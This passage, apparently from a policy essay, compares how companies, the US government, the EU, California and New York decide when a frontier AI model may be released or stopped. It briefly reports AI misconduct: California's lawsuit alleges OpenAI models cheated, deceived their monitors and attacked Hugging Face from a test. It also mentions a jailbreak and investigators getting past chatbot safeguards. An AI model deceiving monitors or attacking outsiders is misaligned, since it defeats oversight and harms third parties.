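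Another objection is that the rules would protect the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. That is a real danger and a reason to publish the criteria for any limit and let companies appeal. It is a weak argument against a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, because a small company is unlikely to have such a model.

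Others think the proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. thezvi asks him whether he would support one if every relevant country and company took part. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of rivals and how much from wanting the technology sooner.

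## Where governments draw the line

Amodei wants governments to help companies agree on limits, but governments have also been setting their own rules. Like company policies, these rules differ on whether the danger comes from a model's abilities, users, deployment or behaviour. Few let anyone stop a release, but the American government restricted three models in June 2026, the same month it announced it would vet new models only with their developers' consent.

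### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that a developer can submit a model for testing against a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the model a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

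Trump's AI order combines a capability threshold with trusted access, but outsiders can't check either because the threshold is secret and the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), agencies had 60 days to decide which models would count, so they didn't have to set the threshold until August.

This process can't stop a release. Companies take part voluntarily, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

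Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous systems. But Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

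### The ban on foreign users

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, away from foreign nationals. According to the commerce secretary's letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales.

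The letter cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but it didn't explain why these models needed controlling. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026), the company said the technique it had seen revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do much the same. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. Officials may have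 had secret evidence, but without it outsiders can't tell whether the government had found a dangerous ability or overreacted to an ordinary jailbreak.

Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. That seems to make more sense if officials were worried about who could use the model than if they were worried about what it could do, because anyone can try a jailbreak on a public product.

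The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI had rated Sol High for hacking, not Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient, so its own framework would have allowed a wider release. It agreed to the restriction but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The June order gave the government no power to impose the restriction, and the agencies hadn't finished designing the voluntary process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

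The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported the next day that the department had never explained the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. The government had kept a commercial model off the market for nearly three weeks without publishing a threshold, a test result or a reason.

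### Nationality as a measure of danger

Export controls exist to keep technology away from hostile governments, and nationality has some bearing on that. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude for espionage, and a foreign army that obtained a model's weights could keep using them. But this ban covered no Americans and every foreign national, including a British hospital's security team and Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

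If the worry was a jailbreak, an American could have used it just as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one foreign user in 100,000 is a would-be attacker, compared with one American in 300,000. A foreign user is then three times as likely to be an attacker, but the ban turns away 99,999 honest people for each attacker it stops, and it leaves all the American attackers with access. In practice the ban probably stops fewer attackers than this, because a spy can use a stolen account or an American front company.

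The rule is also very hard to follow. The National Law Review warns that it could apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model. An American company could therefore break the rule if one foreign contractor used its sales software. A licence requirement aimed at particular armies, intelligence agencies and their suppliers would have better fitted the laws cited in the letter, and Anthropic might have been able to comply without shutting out everyone else.

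### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it has binding duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* mentions that American companies have signed it.

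Compute determines only which models need a closer look. For those models, the code lists three groups of things that can create risk:

- Capabilities, such as finding software flaws or planning over long periods.
- Propensities, such as a tendency to deceive people, resist changes to the model's goals or collude with other models.
- Affordances and similar factors, which come from the model's surroundings. They include its tools, how closely people oversee it, how many people use it, and how easily someone could steal it or remove its safeguards.

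This covers all four views of where the danger lies. The code is much less specific about how much danger is too much. Each developer must define its own tiers of risk, explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the developer must not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.

Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, set different limits and reach opposite decisions while both follow the code. The European Commission can question their reasoning, though, which a reader of a voluntary company policy can't do. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the AI Act lets the Commission require them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

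### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

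The second condition covers only a model acting without oversight. Even a billion-dollar attack might fall outside the definition if a gang used a model to write the exploit and then directed the attack closely. The law also excludes information that people could already get from other public sources, so what the model adds matters. But it sets no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be. A company that accepts a 1% yearly chance and one that accepts a 0.001% chance could both write policies that comply.

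New York's legislature originally chose a stricter rule for its RAISE Act. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 but removed the ban on deployment. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, is close to California's.

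| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Before release | A public report on the model; large developers must also have a published safety framework and summarise their risk assessments | Much the same |
| Reporting a serious incident | Usually within 15 days | Usually within 72 hours |
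| Power to block a release | None | None |

Both laws allow penalties for a large developer that breaks its own framework. This usefully makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

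### The White House accord and California's lawsuit

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord leaves room for future regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An auditor might persuade a company not to release a model, but the accord can't force the company to follow that advice.

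California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over cyberattacks by the company's models. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

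The suit relies on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that someone's conduct endangers or obstructs the public. These old laws cover a developer's internal use of a model, which rules about release do not. Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a badly secured environment. He therefore places much of the danger in deployment, specifically internal use. But his complaint also concerns the models' behaviour, as it describes models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack outsiders.

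Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could restrict how OpenAI develops and tests later models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with a model that is close to release.

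### A hazard scale and the bills before Congress

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. It bases this approach on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check the safeguards as developers build each model.

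A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own definition of "meaningful" help. But biosafety levels apply to organisms that scientists have studied and laboratories whose ventilation an inspector can test, whereas a model can gain new abilities from better tools after an inspector has assessed it. The proposal is an outline that doesn't define any levels yet, and it doesn't say whether an examiner who found poor safeguards could block a release. It describes penalties only for defence contractors that hide serious risks or ignore warnings.

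Several bills and drafts are more explicit about who could stop a model.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, introduced in the House in November | Abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA, through recommendations that a developer would generally have to follow before release |
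| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July | A serious incident involving a costly, widely sold system | The Department of Homeland Security, by ordering a slowdown or shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in October | A foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

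The American AI Security Act would make something like the June vetting compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it.

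The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack involved an unreleased model and began in a test.

Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to intervene. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department couldn't halt the model itself, nor could any other agency. The draft would probably have prevented an order like the one in June. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls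 the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

The word "imminent" may make the draft's power hard to use. A model with a 1% chance of helping to kill a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, but a judge might reasonably decide that a 1% chance isn't imminent. By the time the danger is plainly imminent, someone may already have stolen the model.

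### Should developers draw the line?

Developers know their models best. They can test a model during training, change a filter within hours and revise a threshold when a test stops working, whereas a law might keep the same threshold for years. The June events strengthen this case. A government in a legal fight with Anthropic took the company's best models off the market without giving a reason, and OpenAI had to seek approval for its customers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which argues for regulation, also complains that the administration has regularly used unspecified criteria to prevent releases.

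Regulators may also lack the tools they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's federal blueprint for relying on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist. It expects these to take years to develop. A hazard scale due in six months faces the same problem.

OpenAI has also argued that broad release makes society safer because more people can help prepare for AI-driven disasters. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes its comparison with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without a ban on driving. The comparison supports the case for government regulation at least as much, because governments wrote the traffic laws and don't let carmakers decide for themselves whether their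 brakes are good enough.

The case against the developers rests on their incentives and their record. A company gets the revenue from an early release, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI secured its tests. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits.

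This seems the stronger case, but the June directive shows what a public rule needs to be better than a company's. The government should publish the threshold, or at least its general terms where details would help attackers. It should give the developer its reasons and a deadline, and let an independent judge review the decision quickly. A regulator can begin before the tests are perfect by making companies justify their own thresholds and rejecting the weakest ones.

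Lawmakers will also have to decide how good safeguards must be. Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January, wants to prohibit releases unless companies prove that their safeguards stop people from using the models to plan terrorist attacks. She cites a government study in which undercover investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within about 12 hours, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). If "prove" means that nobody can break the safeguards, all four would fail, and every other chatbot probably would too. A workable law would have to specify how hard the safeguards must be to break and how much harm is acceptable, and set a stricter standard for more capable models.

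Democrats will control Congress from January, and some Republicans also support rules for frontier models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. Trump has also resisted anything that might slow the industry.
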